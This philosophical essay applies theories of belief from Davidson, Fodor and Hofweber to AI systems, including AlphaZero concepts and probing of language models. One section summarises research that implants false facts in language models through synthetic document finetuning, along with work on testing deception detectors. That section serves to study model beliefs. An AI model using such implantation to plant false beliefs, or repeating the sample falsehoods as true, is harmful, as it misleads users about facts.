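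The theory route has a similar weakness, since a new theory may introduce several new concepts together. We could try to say what one of them means by describing it as the property related in certain ways to certain other properties in the theory. This description quantifies over properties. Read internally, it covers only the properties that English predicates express, with context supplying objects. Trueman reports a reviewer's remark that Hofweber could have avoided the problem of missing concepts by accepting a domain of properties. Trueman replies that Hofweber rejects properties as well as propositions.

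Hofweber's best reply is to ask how people ever learn new concepts. Since 1600, English speakers have become able to talk about quarks. If they did not build the new concept from old words and contact with new objects, the only alternative he sees is holism, the view that a word's meaning depends on the whole language around it. Holism would imply that two sufficiently different languages never express the same thing, which he finds hard to believe. He therefore proposes, as a working hypothesis, that all human languages can express the same things if speakers are allowed arbitrary contexts, though he admits that this may be too naive. The hypothesis also leaves out machines, since he applies it only to human languages and expressly excludes the programming language C++.

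The refinement therefore deals with missing names but has not been shown to deal with missing concepts. The conversation between Trueman's imaginary physicists describes evidence that would count in favour of an inexpressible concept, though it does not prove that one exists. On the higher-order reading, which Trueman prefers, we could accept that evidence and say there is a way for the world to be that present-day English cannot express.

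### Davidson on alien concepts

Davidson argued for a limit much like Hofweber's, but without any premise about that-clauses or quantifiers. In "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974), he attacks the idea that other speakers might have concepts so different from ours that we could never translate them. He notes that people who defend this idea tend to undermine it. For example, the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf claimed that Hopi and English could not be "calibrated", yet he used English to convey what Hopi sentences mean.

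Defenders of the idea that there could be alien sets of concepts say that such a set organises the world or fits it. Davidson answers that one can organise only something that has parts. To organise a wardrobe, for example, we arrange the shirts and shoes in it. A language that organises familiar things must distinguish them in ways that we could recognise. To say that a theory fits all the evidence is just to say that it is true. An alien set of concepts would then belong to a language whose sentences are largely true but which we cannot translate. Davidson denies that we understand what this means, because a theory of truth modelled on Tarski's would have to use a translation of an alien sentence to state when it is true.

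Davidson gives a different argument against partial failure, where we can translate most of a language but not all of it. An interpreter can work out what speakers mean only by assuming that they agree with her on most plain matters. When some sentences still puzzle her, she can conclude that the speakers have either different concepts or different beliefs, and he thinks no evidence could force her to conclude that their concepts are different.

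In "The Myth of the Subjective" (1988), Davidson applies the point to thought. He writes that the idea of a system of concepts forever beyond our grasp is meaningless because of what we mean by a system of concepts, not because of our limitations. On this view, if no interpreter could ever identify what a state of the network is about, that state is not a belief.

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel replied to Davidson by imagining a community of people who never develop beyond a mental age of nine. A philosopher among them could argue as Davidson does that there are no concepts they could not grasp, and he would be wrong. The reply is convincing if "interpreter" means someone with our abilities. Davidson could say that it means any possible interpreter, which would answer Nagel's example because ordinary adults can understand both the nine-year-olds and each other. But then his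 argument allows a network to have beliefs that only another machine could interpret.

Davidson and Hofweber both reject the claim that the network has beliefs forever beyond us. Davidson denies that the state is a belief, while Hofweber's argument concerns only what "something it believes" can mean when an English speaker says it. Davidson's limit is also less strict about vocabulary, because an interpreter may learn new words. The future physicists are a problem for him only if nobody from our time could ever learn to talk with them.

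Davidson's limit comes from his theory of interpretation, not from his paratactic analysis of belief sentences. In Lepore and Loewer's version of that analysis, the network believes something if it has a belief state, and we can add without contradiction that no human utterance matches the state. Someone could therefore accept Davidson's analysis and still allow beliefs that no human can express.

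The higher-order view implies no limit of either kind. Trueman holds that there may be ways for the world to be that nobody could think. This leaves the observer's claim open, as it seemed at the start, but gives no reason to believe that any actual network makes it true.

### Concepts from AlphaZero and words for machines

Some AI researchers claim to have found, in neural networks, concepts that people lack. Lisa Schut, Nenad Tomašev, Tom McGrath and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, studied AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. They compared lines of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse lines it had considered, and looked for directions in its internal activity that separated the two, treating each direction as a candidate concept. They kept the candidates that they could teach to another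 network and that seemed more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human games.

Four leading grandmasters then tried to find the best move in positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new positions of the same kind. All four did better on the new positions than on the first ones.

Hofweber counts a truth as beyond us in principle only if a being who could represent it, and who had mastered our language, still could not communicate it to us. If the grandmasters did acquire AlphaZero's concepts, those concepts are not beyond us in this sense. The way they were taught also fits his account, since a player who can say "This position calls for the same plan as those" is using demonstratives and examples where English has no word.

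The result supports less than this if the grandmasters learned only to choose better moves. A player can improve without being able to state anything new, and four players who find the same move as AlphaZero may rely on different concepts from AlphaZero and from one another. The researchers also discarded concepts that they could not teach to another network, so they were unlikely to find one that nobody can teach. Their success with the rest is weak evidence about the concepts they discarded.

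John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people and machines have different concepts and should develop new words for them. To show that this is feasible, they add a new word to a language model's vocabulary and train only the numbers that represent that word. One new word lets a user control the length of the model's answers, and another makes the answers more varied. English can already express both ideas, so these examples show that one can give a model a new word, but not that the model had a concept English lacked.

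A word for a new machine concept might let people report a belief that they do not understand. Hofweber considers aliens who lend us one of their predicates, and suggests that using it might be enough to represent the property even if we do not grasp it.

Suppose that researchers coin such a word, "blick", and that no earlier speaker could have expressed its meaning in any context. They could then truly say, "Last year the network believed that this position was blick, and nobody could have said so". On Hofweber's reading, this implies that last year the network believed something that nobody could express. But on the same reading, anyone who had said last year "The network believes something that nobody can express" would have spoken falsely, because English then had no sentence containing "blick". Hofweber can avoid this result only by denying that a new word could ever let speakers express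 something that no earlier speaker could have expressed in any context. On the higher-order reading, last year's speaker would have spoken truly.

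## Whether a belief sentence implies an object inside the believer

Researchers can read every number inside a neural network, which they cannot do with a human brain. If the network believes something, it seems natural to expect that they could find the belief in there. Jerry Fodor, an American philosopher of mind, argued for a similar expectation about people and animals. In "Propositional Attitudes" (1978), he held that believing something is a relation between a creature and a sentence inside it. (A propositional attitude is a state such as believing, wanting or fearing that something is the case.)

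Fodor starts from the form of belief sentences, which he takes to relate a believer to an object, and concludes that the object is inside the believer. Davidson accepts that belief sentences have this form but denies that the object has to be inside the believer. Hofweber denies that they have this form, because on his view the that-clause doesn't refer to an object.

### Fodor's inner sentences

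In outline, the argument has three steps:

1. Belief sentences are relational. "The chess program believes that the white queen is in danger" relates the program to whatever the that-clause refers to.
2. So believing is a relation between a believer and an object.
3. So the believer contains a representation, and believing is a relation to that representation.

The evidence for the relational view is grammatical. According to the encyclopedia article *Propositional Attitudes*, philosophers adopted it because "Jones believes that it's raining" reads naturally as relating Jones to a proposition, and Fodor's theory is a variant of that view.

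The third step needs more support, because a believer can stand in a relation to something far away. Fodor does not claim that the step follows by logic alone. He sets out conditions for a good theory of propositional attitudes and argues that inner sentences meet them better than the alternatives do. Protevi (2016), in the class handout *Jerry Fodor, "Propositional Attitudes"*, lists five of them:

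- The theory should treat attitudes as relations.
- It should explain why verbs like "believe" behave so much like verbs of saying.
- It should explain substitution failure.
- It should give the objects of attitudes a logical form.
- It should fit what psychologists discover about mental processes.

Sentences do well on the first four conditions. They have logical form, people say them, and replacing "the white queen" with "the piece Anna carved" produces a different sentence. Fodor therefore considers a theory he credits to Carnap, on which a belief relates a person to a sentence of their own language that they are disposed to utter. This theory has trouble with animals, which seem to have beliefs but no language, and with children, who seem to need beliefs to learn their first language. Fodor still holds that beliefs relate thinkers to sentences, but in his view the sentences belong to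 an inner code, the language of thought, which is the same for every member of a species and which the thinker cannot inspect.

Fodor also considers why the objects of belief should not simply be propositions. He replies that a creature can be related to a proposition only through something physical that expresses it. As Protevi explains the reply, the creature has a causal relation to a particular inner sentence, which expresses the proposition. So Fodor can agree that "believes" relates Jones to a proposition, as long as an inner sentence connects the two.

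*Propositional Attitudes and the Language of Thought* (2020) separates two claims in Fodor's theory. The first is that believing that p is a relation to a token (a particular physical occurrence) of a symbol that means that p. The second is that these tokens have parts arranged like the words of a sentence. A chess program could satisfy the first claim without the second. Suppose it stores a number that is 1 when an enemy piece is attacking the white queen and 0 otherwise. When the number is 1, it might mean that the white queen is in danger, but no part of it stands for the queen.

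In a 1980 paper, Fodor sketches a different argument, which he attributes to the typical cognitive psychologist of the time. To think that Marvin is melancholy is to represent Marvin as melancholy, and nobody can do that without standing in some relation to a representation of Marvin. This argument depends on a claim about what thinking requires, not on the grammar of "believes", so an analysis of belief sentences cannot refute it.

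### Objects that identify a belief from outside

Davidson replied in "Knowing One's Own Mind" (1987) and "What Is Present to the Mind?" (1989), both reprinted in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (2001). He accepts that belief sentences are relational, since he thinks a finite theory of meaning has to treat them that way. But he denies that this implies anything about what is in the believer's mind or brain. The person who ascribes the belief has to identify the object, and the believer need not know anything about it.

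Davidson borrows an example from Quine, who thought that a cat can have beliefs. Saying that the cat believes that food's on may relate the cat to the English sentence "Food's on", but nobody would conclude that the cat knows this sentence. For readers who doubt that cats have beliefs, Davidson gives the example of Sebastian, who knows no English. We can still use an English sentence to say that he believes that Naples is north of San Francisco.

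The move from the first step of Fodor's argument to the second is therefore ambiguous. *Keeping Attitude Metaphysics out of Attitude Ascription Semantics (and Vice Versa)* distinguishes a relational analysis of attitude ascriptions from a relational analysis of the attitudes themselves. "Anna is 170 centimetres tall" relates Anna to the number 170, but her height is not itself a relation to a number. Similarly, a belief sentence might relate the program to an utterance even though the program's state involves no utterance. If "believing is a relation" means only that we describe believing with a relational sentence, it does not follow that there is a representation inside the believer.

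Davidson also argues that no object could do everything philosophers have wanted from an object of thought. They wanted it to determine what a person is thinking, and they wanted the person to know it too well to mistake it for anything else. But every object has features a given person doesn't know about, so there is always a sense in which the person doesn't know which object it is. If thinking meant having such an object before the mind, people could always be wrong about what they were thinking.

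Davidson connects this point with a thought experiment by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. It describes a planet just like Earth, except that the liquid people there call "water" is a different substance, twater, which nobody can yet tell apart from water. A person on Earth has a double there who is physically the same in every relevant respect. Putnam and Davidson agree that the person on Earth has beliefs about water and the double has beliefs about twater, because different liquids have caused them to use the word.

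Putnam concluded that beliefs, as we ordinarily identify them, are not in the head. Davidson answered with an analogy to sunburn. Two people's skin can be in the same condition, but only one of them is sunburned if the sun caused only one of the burns. The sunburn is still a condition of that person's skin. Likewise, a belief can be a state of the believer even though we identify it partly by things outside the believer and by what caused it.

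The argument about self-knowledge has less force against Fodor than Davidson suggests. Davidson includes fragments of "mentalese", another name for the language of thought, among the supposed objects that the mind grasps. But Fodor's inner sentences are supposed to cause behaviour and other thoughts, which they could do even if nobody knew they existed. The thinker does not look at or recognise them. The simpler point about the cat and Sebastian does damage Fodor's argument, because it shows that we cannot tell from a relational sentence where its object is. Fodor can still argue for inner sentences from psychology, his fifth condition, but without support from grammar.

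Davidson denies inner sentences a place in the analysis and goes further, writing that the existence of a belief requires only one object, the believer. He says that being in a state does not require an entity for the believer to be in. On Lepore and Loewer's version of the paratactic analysis, by contrast, the chess sentence does imply that the program has a particular belief state, though not that the state has parts like those of a sentence.

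### Rejecting the first step

Hofweber's position conflicts with the assumption that Fodor and Davidson share. If "that the white queen is in danger" refers to nothing, and "that" doesn't refer either, the chess sentence refers only to the program and perhaps to the queen, so there is no further object to look for, inside the program or outside it. This argument extends what Hofweber says, since his discussion of that-clauses is directed at Schiffer, not Fodor. It relies on his point that a semantic theory can assign a relation to "believes" without showing that the that-clause refers.

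Denying that that-clauses refer does not rule out inner sentences. Someone who accepts Hofweber's account could still put forward Fodor's hypothesis about the program, using the internal reading of "everything" for what the program believes and an ordinary quantifier for the tokens:

⋀p (the program believes that p → some token inside the program means that p)

One conjunct of this infinite conjunction is "If the program believes that the white queen is in danger, then some token inside the program means that the white queen is in danger". The phrase "some token" ranges over physical things, which engineers could look for. No part of the formula refers to a proposition. So Fodor's hypothesis about what is inside believers can be true even if his first premise about belief sentences is false.

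### Measuring with numbers and with sentences

Davidson compares belief with weight to explain how an object can identify a state without being part of it. In the time of William I, a pound weighed the same as 12 ounces, an ounce the same as 20 pennies, and a penny the same as 32 grains of wheat, so a pound weighed the same as 7,680 grains. If a bag of salt balances a pound, we can give its weight with the number 1, 12 or 7,680, depending on the unit. None of these numbers is in the bag, and we do not need to suppose that the bag has an extra object, its weight. We use the numbers only to keep track of how the bag compares in weight with other things.

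Temperature shows more clearly which features of the numbers matter. Someone measures three bowls of water in Celsius and then in Fahrenheit:

| | Celsius | Fahrenheit |
|---|---|---|
| Bowl 1 | 10 | 50 |
| Bowl 2 | 20 | 68 |
| Bowl 3 | 40 | 104 |
| Bowl 2 minus bowl 1 | 10 | 18 |
| Bowl 3 minus bowl 2 | 20 | 36 |
| Larger difference divided by smaller | 2 | 2 |
| Bowl 2 divided by bowl 1 | 2 | 1.36 |

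On both scales, the difference between bowls 2 and 3 is twice the difference between bowls 1 and 2. But bowl 2 has twice the reading of bowl 1 only in Celsius. The conversion formula F = 1.8C + 32 explains why. Subtracting one reading from another removes the 32, and dividing one difference by another removes the 1.8:

(F₃ − F₂) / (F₂ − F₁) = 1.8(C₃ − C₂) / 1.8(C₂ − C₁) = (C₃ − C₂) / (C₂ − C₁)

The 32 added in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't cancel when one reading is divided by another, so the ratio depends on the scale. The Celsius readings therefore don't show that bowl 2 is twice as hot as bowl 1. Converting pounds to grains involves only multiplication, so ratios of weights stay the same.

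Measurement works because the things we measure stand in relations to one another before anyone assigns numbers to them. To compare weights, we can put two objects on a balance and see which pan sinks, or check whether two together balance a third. We then choose numbers whose relations match the results. A full theory of measurement also specifies which other sets of numbers would match them equally well.

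For belief, utterances or sentences take the place of the numbers, and the believer's states take the place of the weighed objects. Davidson mentions two sorts of relation that the sentences have to match. Beliefs have logical relations to one another. For example, the belief that everything is white entails that snow is white. Beliefs also have relations to the world, since the belief that snow is white is true if and only if snow is white. Davidson thinks sentences can keep track of beliefs because sentences have both kinds of relation.

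In a chess program, the measured structure might be a set of connected states. A certain arrangement of pieces puts the program in one state, which we report by saying it believes the black bishop is attacking the white queen. This state regularly leads to another, which we report by saying it believes the white queen is in danger. The second state leads it to move or defend the queen. If no states of the program were connected in such ways, there would be no structure for us to track with belief sentences.

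Davidson defends the indeterminacy of translation by comparing interpretations to temperature scales. Suppose one interpreter takes a speaker's word "Rome" to refer to Rome. A second takes it to refer to the area 100 miles south of Rome, and takes "is a city in Italy" to apply to areas 100 miles south of Italian cities. On both interpretations, "Rome is a city in Italy" is true in the same circumstances. Davidson thinks that nothing about the speaker makes one interpretation right and the other wrong, just as nothing about the weather makes 0 °C right and 32 °F wrong. But an interpreter has to use one interpretation throughout. Someone who took "Rome" from one and "is a city in Italy" from the other would get false results, as would someone who read a Fahrenheit thermometer as if it were in Celsius.

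Fodor thought that indeterminacy of this kind would threaten the reality of beliefs. Davidson compares this to thinking that a yardstick must differ from itself because it is both one yard and 36 inches long. Davidson thinks Fodor sees a threat only because he assumes that the thinker grasps the object used to identify a thought, so that different objects would mean different thoughts.

Other philosophers, including Robert Matthews, have treated the comparison with measurement as a general theory of belief ascription. On this theory, ascribing a belief means specifying a psychological state by its place in a space of measurement, as we specify a temperature by its place on a scale. A complete theory would have to describe the structure of the states and show that sentences can represent it. Davidson only outlines that structure, so it is unclear how close the comparison is.

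The comparison may also fail to remove the worry about whether beliefs are real. We can check that pounds and grains report the same facts because a balance lets us compare objects without using either unit. Davidson says that our sentences are the only measure we have of the mental. When two interpretations of a speaker disagree, we can't examine the structure they are supposed to capture without using sentences. The comparison therefore leaves open whether there is a fact for the two interpretations to describe, even though it shows that differing reports can describe one fact.

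A further difficulty is that Davidson accepts that some indeterminacies affect truth values. The man with the refrigerator said something false according to the report about a hippopotamus, but something true according to the supposedly equally correct report about an orange. Changing from Celsius to Fahrenheit never has this effect, since a day that is below freezing on one scale is below freezing on the other. Davidson could answer that the two reports belong to complete interpretations, which also differ about what the man's other words mean in ways that compensate. The comparison would then apply to whole interpretations, and single belief reports would be less like temperature readings than the example suggests.

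Even if the comparison between belief reports and temperature readings succeeds, it leaves open Fodor's hypothesis that belief depends on an inner sentence. The temperature of a gas depends on the motion of its molecules, even though the number that reports it is not in the gas. Similarly, whether someone believes that the white queen is in danger might depend on an inner sentence, even though the English sentence in the report is not inside them. Researchers have to examine the believer to find out whether it does.

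### The search for beliefs in neural networks

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what an AI system does by studying its internal mechanisms. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that they should aim to describe the system's propositional attitudes. Finding out which concepts are active is not enough, in his view, because a system in which *kill* and *humans* are active could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Knowing the content isn't enough either, because a system could represent a war as something that has happened or as something to bring about.

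Chalmers proposes a long-term project called thought logging, which would build a system to record an AI system's most relevant attitudes over time. The log would have to cover both occurrent and dispositional attitudes. Occurrent attitudes are active at a particular moment, and in a neural network they would be in the activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. Dispositional attitudes are usually inactive, like a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France, and they would be in the network's weights, the numbers that stay the same from one input to the next.

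To avoid disputes about whether AI systems have minds, Chalmers also allows "generalized" propositional attitudes, which need not be beliefs or desires in the ordinary sense. He thinks even a thermostat plausibly represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and has the goal of reaching 70 degrees. The contents of these attitudes need not be structured like sentences, so a mouse's map-like representation of a place would count too.

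Chalmers describes attitudes as relations to propositions, but the project does not depend on that description. Suppose the log for a chess program contains the entry "believes that the white queen is in danger". For Davidson, the entry uses an English utterance to identify a state, and a log with different entries could be equally correct. For Hofweber, the entry specifies what the program believes without referring to a proposition. Only Fodor's theory requires such an entry to correspond to a particular symbol inside the program. None of these philosophers draws this comparison.

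One of the main tools for such research is the probe, a small separate program that receives part of a network's internal activity but not the text the network is processing. Researchers give the network many sentences they know to be true or false, and train the probe to tell the two groups apart from the activity each sentence produces. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare using a probe with scanning someone's brain while they consider a claim, and trying to tell from the scan alone whether they believe it.

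Herrmann and Levinstein look for what they call an internal representation of truth. They define this as a mechanism by which a model can mark a sentence as true or false, or with some degree of confidence, and then use the mark to work out what to output. They propose four requirements for calling such a representation belief-like:

- **Accuracy:** it should generally mark true sentences as true in areas the model has learned about.
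- **Coherence:** it should respect logical relations, for example by not marking both a sentence and its negation as true.
- **Uniformity:** it should work in the same way across different subjects.
- **Use:** the model should rely on it in producing its output.

A representation can meet each requirement to a greater or lesser degree. The requirement of use matters because a probe can detect information that makes no difference to what the model does. A probe can also combine pieces of information that the model keeps apart. A chess network might record where the bishop and the queen stand without computing that one attacks the other. A sufficiently powerful probe could compute this from the two positions, and its success would be evidence about the probe rather than the network.

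Herrmann and Levinstein do not claim that every believer needs an internal representation of truth. They point out that many accounts of belief do not require one, and that people explained one another's behaviour by beliefs long before they could examine brains. They recommend looking inside language models because behavioural evidence was limited when they wrote, while researchers have complete access to the models' internal activity. We can find out which of two events a person thinks more likely by letting them choose which to bet on, but a language model cannot receive the winnings and may not care about money.

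### Implanting a false fact

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to make language models believe false statements, then used probes and tests of behaviour to check how closely the results resembled ordinary knowledge. Most of their experiments used Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and 24 false statements, usually implanted one at a time. Some were plausible, such as the claim that the golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022. Others contradicted basic science, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

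The researchers compared three methods. In the first, they put the false statement into the model's instructions, using the most effective of 20 prompts. In the second, they directly altered the parts of the model associated with a particular fact. In the third, synthetic document finetuning, they trained the model on 40,000 generated documents that treated the statement as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

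One statement was that people normally bake cakes at 450 °F, when the usual temperature is 350 °F. To test whether a model would apply the claim as well as repeat it, the researchers asked it to write code for a smart oven, answer questions about bakery safety rules, and estimate a bakery's maintenance costs, which depend on how long ovens last at a given temperature. Models that had received the claim in their instructions or through the documents usually answered in line with it. Altering the models directly was much less successful.

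The difference between instructions and documents appeared when the researchers challenged the models. They told a model that someone had just trained it on something false and that it should answer from first principles. They also had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. Models that had the claim only in their instructions often abandoned it, while models trained on the documents usually kept it, unless it was one of the most implausible claims. Some of the models trained on the documents tried to persuade the other model.

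For the probes, Slocum and colleagues used 200 general-knowledge questions with true and false answers. They then applied each probe to two statements, the implanted claim and the truth, and counted an implantation as successful only if the probe classified the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false. Both the instructions and the documents did well on this test except with the most implausible claims. So the probes gave similar results for models that gave up a claim when challenged and models that defended it.

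A stricter test used a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true statements in it and used 20 others that they did not implant. For each of the 60 statements, they trained a probe on the other 59 and tested it on the one left out. The probes distinguished most of the implanted falsehoods from truths, but failed on all the false statements about events after the model's training data ended and on three of the five plausible false statements about earlier events.

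The researchers warn that a model may believe a statement even if a probe can distinguish it from ordinary knowledge. The generated documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have detected traces of this. The researchers included implanted truths to reduce the problem, since a probe that detected only artificial training would have misclassified those too.

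*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) later tried to produce the effect of the documents with a statement in the model's instructions. It trained a model on about 200 to 500 documents per fact, pairing each document with a system message that stated the fact. For comparison, it trained 25 other models on one fact each, with 10,000 documents per fact. Stating a fact in the instructions worked better on the model trained with system messages than on a model without this training, but the resulting belief was still too weak to survive repeated challenges.

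It would be circular to use models trained to hold a belief as known cases of belief when testing methods for detecting belief. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) makes a similar point about researchers who want a model that believes a falsehood so they can test lie detectors. Training a model on documents that assert the falsehood does not guarantee that the model will believe it. The researchers have to check, and they can only use the methods they would use to check any other belief.

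### What success and failure show

Slocum and colleagues do not discuss how their results bear on Davidson's or Hofweber's analysis. Suppose a probe classifies "Cakes are best baked at 450 °F" as true for a model trained on the documents. This gives some support to Fodor's theory, on which a believer contains something that represents what it believes, but it is weak evidence for an inner sentence. The researchers supplied the English sentence as input, and the probe detected a difference in how the model processed it. To support Fodor's full theory, they would have to find a structured symbol with parts for cakes and temperatures, and show that it affects the model's answers even when nobody supplies the sentence.

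A failed probe would count against Fodor's theory only if the search had been thorough, because the model might store the belief in a form that the probe cannot read or in a part that nobody has examined. But if researchers established that the model contained no representation of the claim, Fodor would have to conclude that the model did not believe it, however it behaved.

Davidson would not have to draw that conclusion. On his view, the English sentence identifies the model's state by its place in a pattern, and no single part of the model need correspond to the sentence. For the same reason, a successful probe is not enough to show that the model has the belief. Models with the cake claim in their instructions passed the standard probe test, but many dropped such claims under pressure. If a belief's place in the pattern matters more than what a probe finds inside the model, this behaviour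 is a reason to doubt that the probe detected a belief. Internal evidence matters more on Lepore and Loewer's version, which requires the model to have a state that matches the speaker's utterance. A probe might help to find that state, but it would not show that the state was a belief.

If Davidson is right about Twin Earth, even a perfect probe could not always show, by itself, what a network believes. Two networks could have exactly the same weights even though one was trained on texts by people surrounded by water and the other on texts by people surrounded by twater. Every probe would give the same results for both, but if causal history helps determine content, their beliefs could differ. To report them correctly, someone would have to know where the training texts came from. Davidson developed this argument for people, whose thoughts he believed must ultimately rest on direct causal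 contact with the world. Whether training on other people's texts could provide enough contact for a network to have beliefs at all is a separate question.

On Hofweber's analysis, that-clauses do not refer. This is a claim about English, so probe results neither confirm nor refute it. The analysis also does not specify where to look for a belief. "The model believes that cakes are best baked at 450 °F" specifies a content, and whether the model has a belief with that content depends on what believing requires. If believing requires an internal mark that guides output, as Herrmann and Levinstein propose for language models, a probe combined with evidence that the model uses the mark could help show that the sentence is true. If believing requires only certain patterns of behaviour, the sentence could be true even if every probe failed.

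The model that learned the inverse cube law is harder to describe on any of these views. It used the false law to solve physics problems, but when the researchers asked it to criticise a text that stated the law, it identified the law as false. Fodor might say that an inner sentence guides one process and not the other. Davidson might say that the model's behaviour is too inconsistent for either "It believes the law" or "It doesn't" to be a good report. Hofweber's account of the that-clause fits both descriptions, because the clause specifies the same content in each and the uncertainty is about the word "believes".

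## Davidson's conditions for belief in animals and computers

Whether Slocum and colleagues' model believed the inverse cube law depends on what something must be like to have beliefs. Davidson gave an account of this in a separate group of essays, which discuss animals ("Thought and Talk", 1975, and "Rational Animals", 1982) and computers (two essays of 1990). He concluded that creatures without language have no beliefs. He thought a computer could have beliefs, but that producing the right words would not be enough.

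### The dog and the oak tree

In "Thought and Talk", Davidson argues that a creature cannot have thoughts unless it interprets the speech of another. By "thoughts" he means beliefs, desires, intentions and the other propositional attitudes. He does not mean that thinking is silent speech, and he allows thoughts for which the thinker has no words. He thinks neither thought nor language can be fully explained in terms of the other.

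Both essays discuss a dog described by the American philosopher Norman Malcolm. In the 1982 version, the dog is chasing the neighbour's cat, which runs towards an oak but swerves at the last moment and disappears up a maple. The dog does not see this, so it paws at the oak and barks up into its branches. People watching from a window would say, "He thinks that the cat went up that oak tree", and Malcolm holds that they could well be right.

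The oak happens to be the oldest tree in sight. Davidson asks whether the dog believes that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight, and whether it believes that the cat went up the same tree as last time. He finds it hard to make sense of these questions. He doubts that we are using "thinks" to ascribe a belief if we cannot say whether swapping one description of the tree for another would make the ascription false.

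Davidson argues that the dog would need some way of thinking about the oak even if the sentence is relational in Quine's sense, so that it says of the oak that the dog thinks the cat went up it. To think of the oak as a tree, the dog would need many general beliefs, for example that trees grow, need soil and water, and burn. No single one of these beliefs is required, but without a good number of them, we would have no reason to say that the dog's belief is about a tree. The dog would also need beliefs about cats, and about this cat, such as that it is still nearby. Even wondering whether a gun is loaded requires a person to have beliefs such as that a gun is a weapon and a lasting physical object.

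Davidson also thinks that a belief's logical relations to other beliefs help to make it the belief it is. A creature can therefore have beliefs only if they fit together to some degree. For this reason, he calls any creature with propositional attitudes rational, even if many of its beliefs are foolish.

Davidson's questions about the oak may be easier to answer than he suggests. The dog presumably has no information about the ages of trees, so "The dog believes that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight" seems false, just as the sentence about the piece Anna carved seems false of the chess program. We could test whether the dog believes that the cat went up the same tree as before. If the dog ran to this oak whenever it lost sight of the cat, and ignored nearer trees, we would have some reason to say it remembered the cat going there.

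The dependence of one belief on many others is a more serious difficulty. In *Animals, Thoughts and Concepts*, Hans-Johann Glock (2000) accepts that it limits what animals can think, but argues that they can still have simple thoughts that they can express in behaviour without language. The dog might lack our concept of a tree and still have a belief that English expresses only roughly as "The cat is up there". Davidson concedes that the need for many beliefs suggests only that there cannot be much thought without language, so he needs another argument to show that there can be none.

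### Surprise, error and language

In "Rational Animals", that argument has the following structure:

1. Every propositional attitude requires beliefs.
2. A creature can have beliefs only if it has the concept of belief.
3. A creature can have the concept of belief only if it has language.
4. So a creature without language has no propositional attitudes.

Davidson supports the second premise with an example about surprise. He believes there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds no coin. If he merely stopped believing in the coin, he would have changed his mind without being surprised. To be surprised, he has to notice the contrast between what he believed before and what he believes now. He then believes that his earlier belief was false, which is a belief about a belief. Davidson claims that any creature with a general stock of beliefs must be open to such surprises. Such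 a creature has the concept of a state that can be correct or incorrect, and so it has an idea of a reality that does not depend on what it believes.

An opponent of Davidson can describe the dog without granting that belief requires the concept of belief. Suppose the dog finally sees the cat in the maple and runs there. It first believed that the cat was in the oak, and now believes that the cat is in the maple. One belief about the cat has replaced another. Malcolm accepts that animals have beliefs of this simpler sort and keeps the word "thought" for the more reflective sort, which he agrees requires language. Glock also rejects Davidson's claim.

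Davidson's claim addresses a real problem, since an animal can tell colours apart, learn to find more food, and respond to new things as it did to similar old ones. He thinks it could do all this without having any beliefs. The ability to recognise an error would then separate creatures with beliefs from those without. But someone could choose a different criterion, such as the ability to use one piece of information for many purposes. Although the coin example shows what human surprise is like, it doesn't establish that every believer must be capable of surprise.

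Davidson discusses another imaginary animal, this one invented by the philosopher Donald Weiss. Arthur is a "superdog" from another planet who hatches on earth, has no language and never meets another creature. One day he heats a piece of shiny metal but cannot hammer it into shape. He paces, sits still for fifteen minutes, then leaps up and builds a much larger fire. This time the metal gives way. Weiss thinks we would have strong evidence that Arthur had reflected on his own beliefs. Davidson agrees that Arthur has reflective thoughts if he is surprised. If Weiss has described the case correctly, Arthur is a counterexample to the third premise, so Davidson has to deny that Arthur is surprised.

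Davidson supports the third premise by appealing to conversation. When two people disagree about whether the coin is in the pocket, they have to be thinking about the same pocket, and each has to understand that the other could be wrong. They therefore have the concept of a shared world. But Davidson needs to show that a creature could not get the contrast between belief and truth in any other way, and he admits that he does not know how.

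Instead he offers an analogy. If he were bolted to the earth, he could tell an object's direction but not its distance. If he could move, he could observe the object from two places and triangulate its position, as surveyors do. Davidson suggests that we get our idea of objective truth from another kind of triangulation, in which two creatures respond to the same object and language connects them.

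The analogy makes it plausible that conversation can give us the concept of error, but not that only conversation can. Suppose an animal could tell that its rival was searching for food where the food no longer was. It would be distinguishing where the food was from where the rival took it to be, without exchanging words. Only experiments could show whether any animal does this, but if one did, it would count against the third premise.

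In *Crediting Animals with the Ability to Think*, Pompe-Alama suggests that philosophers overemphasise language because they attend too much to how we experience our own thinking. This might explain why Davidson's conclusion attracts people. But his argument in "Rational Animals" is about the concept of truth, not inner experience, so a critic still has to say which premise is false.

### Explaining a dog and explaining a missile

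We often explain what a dog does by saying what it believes and wants, and these explanations work well. Davidson accepts this but denies that it proves dogs have beliefs. He imagines someone who knows nothing about heat-seeking missiles and explains a missile's path by supposing that it wants to destroy an aeroplane and believes it can do so by turning. With no better explanation, this person might be justified in saying so, but would still be wrong. The missile moves as it does because its builders had the desire and the beliefs.

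Dogs differ from missiles in that their behaviour is far more varied, and we often have no better way of explaining it. Davidson therefore thinks that we can go on talking about what dogs believe, as long as we recognise that the explanation assumes more than their behaviour requires. (He adds that he sees no reason to be less kind to creatures without thoughts.)

In "Thought and Talk", Davidson describes a general problem with explaining behaviour by beliefs. A man raises his arm because he wants to attract a friend's attention and believes that raising his arm will do it. A different belief and desire could explain the same movement equally well, and even a large sample of his actions would leave many combinations open. The philosopher Frank Ramsey showed how to narrow down these combinations. If a person's choices form a consistent pattern, one can calculate from them how strongly the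 person believes various things and how much they want various outcomes.

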